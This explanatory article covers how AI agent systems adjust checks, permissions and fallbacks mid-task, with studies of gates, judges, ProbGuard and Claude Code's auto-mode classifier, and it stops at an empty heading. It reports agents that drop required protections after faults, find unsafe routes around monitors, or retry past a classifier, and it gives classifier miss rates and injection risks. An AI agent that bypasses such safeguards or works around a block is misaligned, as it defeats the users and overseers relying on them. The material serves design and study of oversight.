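# How AI agents change their checks, permissions, fallbacks and sources during a task

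## What does it mean for an agent to change its safeguards during a task?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until the task ends. A safeguard is any mechanism around the agent that checks, limits, redirects or undoes what it does. Examples include a rule that blocks uploads to unknown addresses, a permission to read files but not delete them, and a manager who has to approve each payment.

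The simplest arrangement is to fix an agent's checks, permissions, fallbacks and sources before it starts. Many systems instead adjust these safeguards during the task. They check some steps more thoroughly than others, grant a permission for a few minutes and then revoke it, replace a broken tool, or switch from a stored note to a live database. Each of these changes alters what protects the user at that moment, though developers may think of some of them as ordinary error handling.

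### How an agent acts

A language model without tools can only list the steps for the user, who then opens the document, creates the ticket and sends the email, as Granados describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). An agent takes those steps itself. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as working in a four-part loop: it observes the current state, reasons about what to do, acts, and updates its memory with the outcome. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes an agent in programming terms, as a model that runs tools in a loop until it meets a stop condition.

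The model can act on files and servers only through tool calls, which are written requests that name a tool and the arguments to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the operation and returns the result. Because the harness runs the operation, it can refuse or delay a call whatever the model has written.

The common interface to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port, one plug for many devices. A program called a server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a list of expected inputs, and any application that supports the protocol can present those tools to its model. When the project released the current version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That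 figure measures uptake by developers, not the number of working agents.

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which tool to call. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool can also pause to ask for confirmation. The server replies that it needs input, and the application asks the user, then resends the original call with the answer. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a tool error is returned as a result that the model can read and try to recover from. A protocol error does not reach the model, so the surrounding application has to handle it.

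### One task, four kinds of change

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, uses a task that shows all the kinds of change. An agent must upload a report to an outside service, but first it must scan the report for sensitive information and confirm that the upload is authorised. The scan and the authorisation are obligations, conditions that must hold before a sensitive action takes effect, whichever route the agent took to it. The upload is the sensitive action because nobody can take the data back afterwards.

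Suppose the agent begins by opening a few drafts to find the right one. The system applies a light validation check to these reads, using a few lines of code to confirm that each file is inside the project folder. This check is a deterministic gate, meaning that it always gives the same result for the same input. The scan then finds a column that may contain customers' names. The system now adds a heavier check, in which a person or a model judge (a language model that assesses another model's action) reviews the column before the upload. The timing of a check matters as much as its strength. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks before, during and after execution, and a check after an upload can only detect a leak that has already happened.

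Permissions can also change during a task. The agent starts with permission only to read files. Once the authorisation service confirms the upload, the system grants permission to send this one file to this one address, and withdraws it after the transfer. If the scanner has returned garbled output twice, the system lowers the scanner's trust level, which is an estimate of how reliable the tool is, but doesn't change the agent's permission to call it.

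Permission is what the harness allows an agent to do, while trust is an estimate of reliability, and either can be high while the other is low. In a worked example from *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), an agent has to rebook a cancelled flight. It picks the earliest feasible replacement, which costs more than the traveller has allowed it to spend, and a control layer outside the agent denies the request before it goes out. The agent was able to search for flights but lacked the authority to buy that one. An agent can also have permission where trust is low. A tool can carry notes about its own behaviour, and Model Context Protocol (2025) requires applications to treat those notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An agent may therefore have permission to call a tool even though the tool's description of itself is untrusted.

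Now the scanning service goes down. Ma and colleagues note that agents commonly retry, call a different tool, switch to another Skill (a reusable package of instructions and scripts for a type of task) or build a new plan. A system can also bring in a person or stop safely. All of these are fallbacks, but they differ in what they preserve. A second scanner that reads the current file meets the obligation, while a direct upload fails to meet it even though the user receives exactly what they asked for. If no safe route remains, Ma and colleagues count stopping as the correct outcome.

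Designers have to decide in advance what happens when a check is unavailable. A system that fails open lets the upload proceed without the scan, while one that fails closed holds it. Failing open is reasonable for a spell-checker, but failing closed is the safer default for a scan that protects customers' data. The drawback is that one broken scanner can halt every upload in the office.

The remaining kind of change is to the agent's grounding source, which is whatever it relies on for facts, such as whether the upload is authorised. A note in its stored memory may record that the finance director agreed last week, while the live authorisation service holds a newer answer. A sensible system might accept the note when the agent drafts a covering email but require the live service for the upload. These kinds of change can overlap. If the live service fails and the agent goes back to the note,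 it has used a fallback, changed its grounding source and weakened the authorisation.

### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

Software that adjusts itself is much older than language models. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) argued that computing systems were becoming too complex for human administrators and would have to manage themselves according to high-level objectives. Their basic unit joins a managed element, such as a database or a printer, to an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the element, analyses what it observes, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. Engineers abbreviate this scheme to MAPE-K.

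*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the managed system, which deals with the user's problem, from the managing system, which deals with how the managed system should adapt. The same division applies to agents. In the upload task, the managed system is the agent with its tools, files and current plan, and the managing system is whatever decides how thoroughly to check, what to permit and where to turn after a failure.

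| Part of the loop | Its job | In the upload task |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collect signals from the managed system and its surroundings | Record that the scanner timed out and that the report has not changed |
| Analyse | Decide whether the goals still hold | Authorisation stands; the scan is missing |
| Plan | Choose an adaptation | Use a second scanner and keep the upload permission closed |
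| Execute | Apply the adaptation | Redirect the call and refuse any upload in the meantime |
| Knowledge | Hold what the other parts share | The two obligations, the approved scanners, their trust levels, the results so far |

Everything after the first row depends on a signal arriving. *Kaer* (2026), a replanning system for groups of agents, starts to replan only when an agent explicitly reports a failure. If an agent does not detect that its part of the work has failed, the system counts every subtask as complete and does not replan. This is a silent failure, meaning that the agent does not report it and the output looks normal. In the upload task, a silent failure would occur if the scanner returned an empty page and the agent took it for a clean result.

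One managing system could in principle control many settings. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) sketches a single MAPE-K controller that would tune the choice of model, the threshold at which a request counts as a safety matter, the access rules and callers' reputation scores, all using one measure of how well sessions turn out. The paper presents this as an open research opportunity and gives no evidence that such a controller works.

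### When a language model does the controlling

The managing part of earlier self-adaptive software typically relied on rules, search procedures or control algorithms. Using a language model there lets it handle a wider range of situations. Li and colleagues list uses for every part of the loop. A model can turn free-form logs into structured records, reason from a tool's documentation when it plans, reflect on failed attempts, and build up the shared knowledge from plain descriptions. In the upload task, the scanner might reject the report with a message about a new file size limit. A fixed rule would detect only that the call had failed, while a language model could read the message and have the report scanned in two halves.

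A managing system that uses a model as its judge has the same weaknesses as the agent it manages. The judge may give different verdicts on the same request. Its false-positive rate (the share of acceptable actions it wrongly blocks) and miss rate (the share of unacceptable actions it lets through) are both above zero. The judge also reads text from outside sources, so prompt injection (hidden text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions) can reach it as well as the agent.

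Another difficulty is that the two parts may not be separate. Kephart and Chess expected that the distinction between manager and managed element might one day "melt away" and become merely conceptual. In a bare agent it already has, because the model working towards the upload also decides what to do about the failed scan. They also foresaw that a component whose supplier failed might find a new one without diagnosing the failure. This is good practice for a print server, but an agent that treats a failed scan the same way may bypass the protection along with the fault. The two parts stay separate only if the model proposes the change and something outside the model, which it cannot edit, decides whether the upload may run.

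### Three older designs

Fault-tolerance engineers faced a similar problem with ordinary software that they could not fully trust. Brian Randell developed the recovery block at Newcastle in the early 1970s, and the lecture slides *Backward error recovery* set out its steps. The program saves its state, runs its preferred routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and tries an alternative, repeating this until one passes. If none passes, it reports an error. This pattern fits scanning the report well, since a failed scan leaves nothing to undo. It does not fit the upload, which the program cannot undo once the outside service has received the file, so the acceptance test has to run before the upload.

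The circuit breaker began as an electrical device. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, mention it as a safety device that acts when a system leaves its normal operating bounds, here when the current grows too large. Software engineers use the same name for a component that counts failed calls to a service and, past a threshold, stops sending calls for a while before trying again. This would keep the agent from calling a dead scanner forty times in a row, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do instead. The word "open" can mislead, because an open circuit breaker blocks calls, while a check that fails open lets the action through.

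Simplex, the architecture that Sha and colleagues describe in the same report, comes closest to what agent designers now need. Lui Sha restated the idea in a better-known 2001 paper, which Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, summarises as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains it with a sorting program. Engineers have a slow routine that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast routine rearrange the list but not add, remove or alter items. They also set a timer and check whether the output is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the fast routine finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one does the job, so the result is always correct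 and usually fast.

Aircraft commands can't be tested so neatly, because nobody can tell in the moment whether a complex controller's command is the right one. Sha proposes checking instead whether the aircraft would still be within its stability margin after the command. The system rejects commands that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without proof that they are right. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should stay within the range that a simpler secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, can handle. The scheme works only if faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them.

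An agent doesn't fully meet these conditions, because no test for "this report contains nothing sensitive" is as quick and certain as a test for whether a list is in order. The decision whether to switch to the backup will therefore sometimes be wrong. But the backup itself can be simpler than an aircraft's, which has to be able to fly, because an upload agent can often use one that holds the file and notifies somebody. The protection condition still applies in full, and an agent that can rewrite the rules of its own upload gate violates it.

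### The case for adjustable safeguards, and the case against

Fixed settings fit long tasks worst. If an agent reads two hundred files before it uploads one, a rule strict enough for the upload makes every read wait for approval, while a rule loose enough for the reads leaves the upload almost unguarded. With fixed permissions, an upload right granted at the start also stays open while the agent reads documents from strangers. Al-Refai and colleagues argue that trustworthiness cannot be a static property of such systems, because errors accumulate over the agent's loop and some actions are irreversible. They point to ISO 21448, an existing safety standard under which designers define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it has left them and trigger a safe fallback.

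Adjustment can also mean less checking. Sha and colleagues proposed in 1995 that a new component should start out with safety checks and close monitoring, even though these slow the system somewhat, and that engineers could reduce these protections as the component's risk fell. Strict checks alone don't guarantee safe and correct work, though the evidence here is a single study described in a survey by Dantas and colleagues. In that study, a monitor blocked the great majority of unsafe actions, but the agents still completed few tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

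One objection to adjustable safeguards is that they can change wrongly. The system may misread a failure, or act on an approval that has become outdated since it was checked. An attacker may cause the failure on purpose, for instance by using up a request quota that the scanner shares with other programs. Ma and colleagues have recorded agents that dropped a required protection after such faults. Adjustable systems are also harder to test. A fixed gate has one behaviour to examine, whereas eight safeguards that can each be on or off have 256 combinations. Kephart and Chess warned that tuning one large subsystem, such as a database or web server, can have unanticipated effects on the whole system. AI agents carry a further risk because they can take instructions from incoming mail, which those subsystems do not.

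Ma and colleagues answer the objection by separating what the agent may change from what it may not. The agent may choose another scanner or make a new plan, but the scan is still required if a tool fails, and the system checks that requirement again immediately before the upload. This seems the right division, although it assumes that someone has written the obligations down correctly. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. If nobody has written an obligation down, or a model has mistranslated it, the system will not preserve it when the agent changes its plan, however strictly it enforces the others.

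## Which steps should be checked, and with which check?

A check prevents only the errors it can detect, so designers have to match checks to errors before deciding how often to run them. They also have to decide what happens after a rejection. *VReAct* (2026), a design for adding verification to agents, counts a check as verification only if the software controlling the agent enforces the verdict. This excludes critiques that the agent may ignore. It also excludes rules that only stop the agent from repeating a call, because those rules don't assess correctness. The design also limits how many times a check can reject the agent's attempts. At that limit, the system abstains and reports where the attempt failed instead of returning a degraded answer.

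### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it can detect | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | Violations that code can decide from the proposed call and current records | Milliseconds, plus the work of writing the rule | Missing or badly written rules, which fail the same way every time |
| Classifier | Patterns that resemble its training examples | One short pass through a model | Misses on unfamiliar cases; false alarms on harmless lookalikes |
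| Model judge | Problems that depend on context, such as whether the user asked for the action | One or more full model calls | Inconsistent verdicts; misleading text in the material it reads |
| Executable test | Wrong behaviour when the code or change runs | Seconds to hours, and a safe place to run it | Passes for anything the tests leave out; random failures in an unstable environment |

Deterministic gates usually add the least overhead. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports that such gates added a median of 12.4 milliseconds in a prototype for managing cloud servers. How many errors they catch depends on how much of the problem can be decided by code. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested them on shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. Checks on a command's syntax and on the program it calls caught half of all errors and blocked no correct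 commands. A further check on each command's options, which relied on the programs' help text, caused all the false positives. A stricter version of the gate, which blocks a command when its checks are inconclusive, caught 95.8% of errors but also blocked 7.0% of correct commands.

A classifier, such as the one that screens actions in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, can flag patterns that no written rule covers. Developers have to choose its threshold, and a stricter one reduces misses but raises more false alarms. Model judges can use more context but cost more. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a study of checks on customer-service and other tool-using agents, estimates $0.013 to $0.023 per task for a judge run through a commercial service. A smaller model that only returns probabilities for fixed questions cost less than $0.002.

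Executable tests give the most direct evidence, but an agent should use them only where a trial run is harmless. A coding agent can run its tests on a copy of the project, but an agent about to send a confidential report to an outside company cannot safely try that first, because a trial would disclose the report.

### One AgentSpec rule, step by step

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules that act on an agent while it works. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. The rule for this case has three parts:

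- The trigger is a transfer. The rule becomes active just before the agent sends any money.
- The condition is that the recipient is not a family member. A short function, which a developer has to supply, returns true or false.
- The enforcement is user inspection. The agent pauses, and the user approves or cancels the transfer.

A transfer to the son therefore goes through, while a transfer to a new colleague also named Bob waits for approval. Instead of requiring approval, a rule can stop the task, run a preset action or have the language model re-examine its plan. The last option makes an otherwise fixed procedure vulnerable to the model's errors again.

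In Wang and colleagues' test, a simulated household robot without their rules carried out many hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With the rules it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. For a coding agent, the rules stopped 333 programs in total, and human inspection released 58 of them as harmless. The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results are better evidence of what the rule language can express than of how it would handle a new danger.

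A language model can also write the rules, with weaker results. When OpenAI's o1 wrote them for the robot tasks, 95.56% of the actions they blocked were unsafe (precision), and they blocked 70.96% of all unsafe actions (recall). One of its rules banned pouring altogether, which would also prevent the robot from watering a plant. For the coding agent, some of o1's rules protected only the configuration files that appeared in its examples.

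### Predicting an unsafe state

Rules like these examine one action at a time. Dantas and colleagues point out that such checks cannot verify actions the agent has not yet generated. ProbGuard (formerly Pro2Guard) instead estimates what the agent is likely to do later.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a household agent that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. The agent must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. For instance, when the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen, the stove came on next in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%.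 The system adds a small constant to the count of every possible transition so it does not treat a rare event as impossible.

These counts form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. In an invented example, an agent standing by a lit stove turns it off 70% of the time and walks out 30% of the time. From outside, it returns 60% of the time and exceeds the ten-minute limit 40% of the time. If *x* is the chance of eventually breaking the limit from the kitchen and *y* is the chance from outside, then *x* = 0.3*y* and *y* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*, so *x* is about 15% and *y* about 49%. A monitor that requires at least a 70% chance of staying safe would act as soon as the agent left the room, before the ten minutes were up.

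In the household tests, a version that prompted the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the unmonitored agent's task completion. Halting the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but reduced task completion more. In simulated driving, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms. It added at most about a tenth of a second of computing time. The method depends on the experts having chosen the right facts and on the agent behaving as it did in the recorded runs. A team that switches to a new language model would need to collect new runs.

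### When is a check worth its cost?

Suppose that a fraction *p* of an agent's proposed actions at some step are wrong, and that a check catches a share *d* of them. Each catch avoids a loss *L*, which is the damage from the action minus the cost of stopping it. The check costs *c* to run. It also blocks a share *f* of correct actions, and each false block costs *B* in delay or rework. Correct actions make up 1 − *p* of the total, so the check is worth running when

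*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

The left side is the expected saving and the right side is the expected cost. The table below applies the rule to an agent that reads a draft report and later uploads the finished version, with the same model judge at both steps. All the numbers are invented.

| | Reading a draft | Uploading the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong (*p*) | 1% | 2% |
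| Share of wrong actions caught (*d*) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss avoided per catch (*L*) | $1 | $5,000 |
| **Expected saving** | **$0.008** | **$80** |
| Cost of running the check (*c*) | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| False-positive rate (*f*) | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of a false block (*B*) | $0.10 | $200 |
| **Expected cost** | **$0.022** | **$3.94** |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

A deterministic gate could still be worthwhile for the draft. It passes the rule even if it catches only half the errors, as long as it costs almost nothing and never blocks a correct read. Developers rarely know *p* or *L* exactly, but rough estimates are enough to tell the two steps apart here because their expected savings differ by a factor of 10,000.

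A second check is worth adding only if it saves more than it costs by catching errors the first one missed. Once the judge has passed an upload, the chance that it is wrong falls from 2% to about 0.41%. A person who catches 95% of the remaining errors saves about $20 per upload, so a $15 review is worthwhile. If the person tends to miss the same errors as the judge and catches only 70%, the review costs more than it saves.

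The rule assumes that the agent would otherwise go ahead. When the possible loss is very large, not acting may be better, and an imperfect check can then become worthless. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent deciding whether to verify a stored memory before acting on it. Past a certain level of possible loss, even a favourable result leaves too much risk, so the agent should stop whatever the result. In the upload example, holding the report costs $200 and a pass still leaves a 0.41% chance of a leak, so a pass justifies the upload only if a leak would cost less than about $48,000. Above that, the system should use a more reliable check or hold the report.

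### False blocks add up

A false-positive rate that looks small at one step can interrupt most long tasks. Suppose an agent takes 100 correct steps, and a check has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking each one, independently of the others. The chance of no false blocks is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Checking only four of the steps lowers that chance to about 4%. At the 7.0% rate that Althoubi measured, at least one false block is slightly more likely than not over ten correct commands.

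Real errors are seldom independent. A gate with a faulty rule blocks the same kind of call every time, so tasks that need that call can never finish, while other tasks run without interruption. The average is still one false block per 100 checks of correct actions, but the blocks affect fewer users, who get stuck repeatedly.

### Selective checking in coding agents

Coding tasks suit experiments on selective checking because they take dozens of steps and end in a result that tests can score. *SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. At selected steps, the agent proposes several actions, a model scores them, and the system runs the highest-scoring one. A step is worth checking this way when the expected improvement from having a choice justifies generating and scoring the alternatives.

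In a preliminary study, the agent's own model, MiniMax-M2.7, scored five alternatives at a time:

| When the system checked | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Near the end of the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The 75.5% baseline is an average of three runs, with a reported spread of ±1.40 points, while each of the other figures comes from a single run. Checking near the end scored 1.6 points higher than checking every fifth step, a difference of eight tasks out of 500. Two single runs of an unchanged agent could easily differ by that much, so the result does not establish that checking near the end is better. The 1.1-point gain over no checks is even less conclusive. The evidence on cost is clearer, since checking every step more than doubled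 the bill for no reliable gain. The reported cost of checking near the end is somewhat too low because it leaves out the separate model that identified the agent's phase.

Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, SWE-Verifier, to choose which steps to check. To create the training data, they took successful solutions by stronger models, sampled five possible actions at each step and ran the distinct ones to observe the results. GPT-5.6 then scored these actions. In use, SWE-Verifier scores the agent's first proposed action. If the score is high, the action runs. Otherwise, the agent generates alternatives for SWE-Verifier to rank.

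This raised MiniMax-M2.7's success from 75.47% to 77.20% (±0.87), checking 3.43% of steps and adding 9% to the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success rose from 72.60% (±0.53) to 74.27% (±1.01) and cost rose 13%. The DeepSeek result is the better evidence, because SWE-Verifier had not trained on that model's actions and the researchers did not tune the threshold separately for it. Together the results make a small benefit plausible. They are weaker evidence for the value of the training, since the same small model without it reached 76.93% on MiniMax-M2.7, although it checked 12.61% of steps. The cost figures exclude the cost of running the small model.

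In another variant, the agent was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and that it should offer varied ones. Its success rate fell by five to six percentage points, to about 70%. These were also single runs, but the drop is well outside the baseline's spread. Zou and colleagues attribute it to the demand for varied proposals, which they say disrupted the agent's shift from exploring the problem to fixing it.

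### When blocking an action helps the task

A block can help an agent succeed, even if it also slows the agent down. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More* using τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. Some of its airline tools accept any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for example, will cancel a reservation even if the policy forbids it. Of the failures by GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, 78% were silent, meaning that the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

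The researchers added four deterministic gates that read the airline's records before the agent changed them. They covered cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and attempts to change a record that the agent had not read. If a gate rejected a call, the tool did not run and the agent received the reason. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same, 12.3 points, in a repeat with new random seeds. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. The improvement was concentrated in tasks where a gate rejected a call. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, though nobody has repeated that test.

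Reddy and colleagues compared the calls each gate blocked with the correct solutions and found that the cancellation gate was right to block all 161 of its calls, while the baggage gate was right in 2 of 42 cases. They credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain, but removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only two points. This comparison is therefore better evidence that the gate is accurate than that it caused the gain. The researchers also wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

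Blocking an action helps the task only if the action is wrong, the tool would have accepted it and the agent can then find a permitted alternative. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. The gate had prevented a forbidden change, but the customer's problem remained unsolved. The gates brought no gain in the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already enforce their own rules. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference within the margin of error, partly because a faulty gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

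Code alone cannot determine whether a customer agreed to a change. *Think Before You Act* therefore presents a system, JevAct, whose Decision Gate combines code with a model judge. A language model turns the written policy into code checks and yes-or-no questions. Before the agent changes a record, the code checks the facts on file and a separate model, Kev, answers the questions about the conversation. Kev's answer counts as a "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. In the telecoms tasks, another check looks for troubleshooting steps the agent has skipped before giving up.

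In those tasks, all eight agents improved. The share of tasks that they solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 points, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. The airline results were mixed. A test of the parts with GPT-4.1 suggests where the airline benefit came from:

| Airline setup with GPT-4.1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every change flagged once, without checking it | 50.0% |
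| Judge's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Code checks and judge | 72.0% |

Each figure comes from one attempt at 50 tasks, so the four-point difference between code alone and the full gate is two tasks. The larger gain from code is consistent with what Reddy and colleagues found in the same airline setting. Simply asking another agent, gpt-oss-120b, to reconsider every change worked as well as the full gate, so some agents may benefit from a second chance rather than from the gate's verdict.

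The telecoms gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer. Of 101 incorrect calls in the development data, 42 passed every question, because the questions covered the company's policy but not the customer's request. The gate also lets the agent's next proposal through without a check after rejecting a record change twice. This keeps a faulty gate from leaving a customer stuck, but it would be the wrong setting for an upload that nobody can undo.

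### Why a model may repeat its own error

A model that reviews its own action usually works from the same conversation and learned knowledge that led to the action. In one of the airline tasks, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without gates solved the task at most once in 16 attempts. Agents with gates solved it all 16 times, because the cancellation gate looked up the facts in the airline's records. In the coding experiments, having MiniMax-M2.7 score its own alternatives at every step cost 3.35 times as much as running it without checks and did not improve its results. It solved 75.27% of tasks with the scoring and 75.47% without checks.

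Some errors occur even though the model has the knowledge to avoid them. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 risky situations in three ways. The models identified the danger more than 98% of the time when a question described the situation in general terms, and 78.2% of the time on average when they were given a detailed record of an agent's actions. When acting as the agent themselves, they behaved safely in at most about a quarter of cases.

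A separate review can recover some of that knowledge, even when the same model does the reviewing. Tang and colleagues used one call to the model to summarise the situation in general terms and another to judge the proposed action from that summary. The average share of safe runs across eight models rose from about 14% to 69%. Most of the models date from 2024, and language models simulated the tools and scored the safety of the runs. Every situation in the recognition tests was risky, so a model that always answered "risky" would have scored perfectly. Those tests therefore don't measure how often such a reviewer would block a harmless action.

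## When should an automatic check hand the decision back to a person?

When an automatic check blocks an action, the agent can look for another route, the task can stop, or a person can decide. Asking a person about every block can cause approval fatigue, because people who answer many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is a useful case because Anthropic replaced most of its approval prompts with a classifier in 2026, and both the company and outside researchers have tested the result.

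Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and some turned the prompts off. Anthropic released auto mode, in which a classifier answers in the user's place, on 24 March 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's launch announcement, also titled *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks, but still recommended running it in an isolated environment. In August it became the default on individual and team plans. By 12 November, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as a special configuration for health data.

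### One command on its way through auto mode

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and some of them sit on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the shared branches, picks those whose names match a pattern and proposes a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted this example from its log of real incidents. Under the current documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code evaluates the command in a fixed order:

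1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule makes Claude Code prompt the user, and an allow rule usually lets the command run.
2. Claude Code approves most reads, and edits to files in the project folder, without a review. Edits to protected files, such as its own configuration, are an exception.
3. The classifier, which is itself a language model, reviews almost everything else.

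No rule covers this deletion and it isn't a file edit, so it goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 tool calls by its staff, 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

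| | Harmless actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage stopped and can release them, so it removes most false alarms but adds some misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. These figures describe the launch version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the default is now Sonnet 5.

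The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier, and it removes tool results because they can contain injected instructions. The classifier therefore can't check facts that appear only in tool results, such as who owns a branch, but it can still compare the command with the request. The user never mentioned shared branches, so the classifier should block the deletion. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent.

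After a block, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The user can carry on with other things. Prompting for every block would noticeably interrupt users, because about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, include at least one block.

### Blocks that a user can lift

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides the classifier's blocking rules into soft and hard denials. A user can override a soft denial, such as the rule against deleting shared branches, with a message that names the operation and its target, but "Clean up the repo" is too general. No message or exception overrides a hard denial in auto mode. The built-in hard denial covers sending data to outside parties, so a user who wants such an upload has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

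A hard denial is still an instruction to a language model, so it works only if the model detects the leak. A deny rule in the permission settings is firmer because it is deterministic and runs before the classifier, and nothing the user says can override it. But it matches the command as written and may miss a different command with the same effect. A limit the user states only in conversation, such as "don't push until I've reviewed", is the least durable. The classifier enforces it only while the message remains in the conversation, and Claude Code may drop that message when it condenses a long session.

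Claude Code also suspends broad allow rules when a session enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves. A user tired of prompts might have allowed every Python command, and a Python program can do almost anything, including deleting branches. If such a rule stayed active, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, do stay active, so a harmful option added to a permitted command could still get through. An optional setting sends every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

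### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session

In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users can't change either number. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

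A session that reaches either limit probably has a lasting problem. If false alarms were independent and occurred at the measured rate of 0.4%, the chance of any given three reviewed actions in a row all being wrongly blocked would be about one in 16 million, and twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 reviewed actions. Anthropic says the usual cause is missing context about the user's infrastructure, for example when the classifier has no information that a server belongs to the company. The user can fix that permanently by describing the server in the settings, which is a better use of their attention than repeatedly approving the same upload.

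An agent that keeps attempting something harmful can also reach the limit, but the limit gives less protection here because it counts only the attempts the classifier blocks. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three would succeed about 43% of the time. The true figure should be lower, because repeated attempts usually resemble each other and a classifier that blocks the first will probably block the next.

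At launch, Anthropic's Claude Code ended an unattended session that reached the limit. The current version instead keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue with other work. It also blocks an action if the server reviewing it returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out. The classifier used to decide on commands that would delete a whole disk or a user's home folder. By default it no longer reviews them, and no allow rule can approve them.

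### Do people catch more than the classifier?

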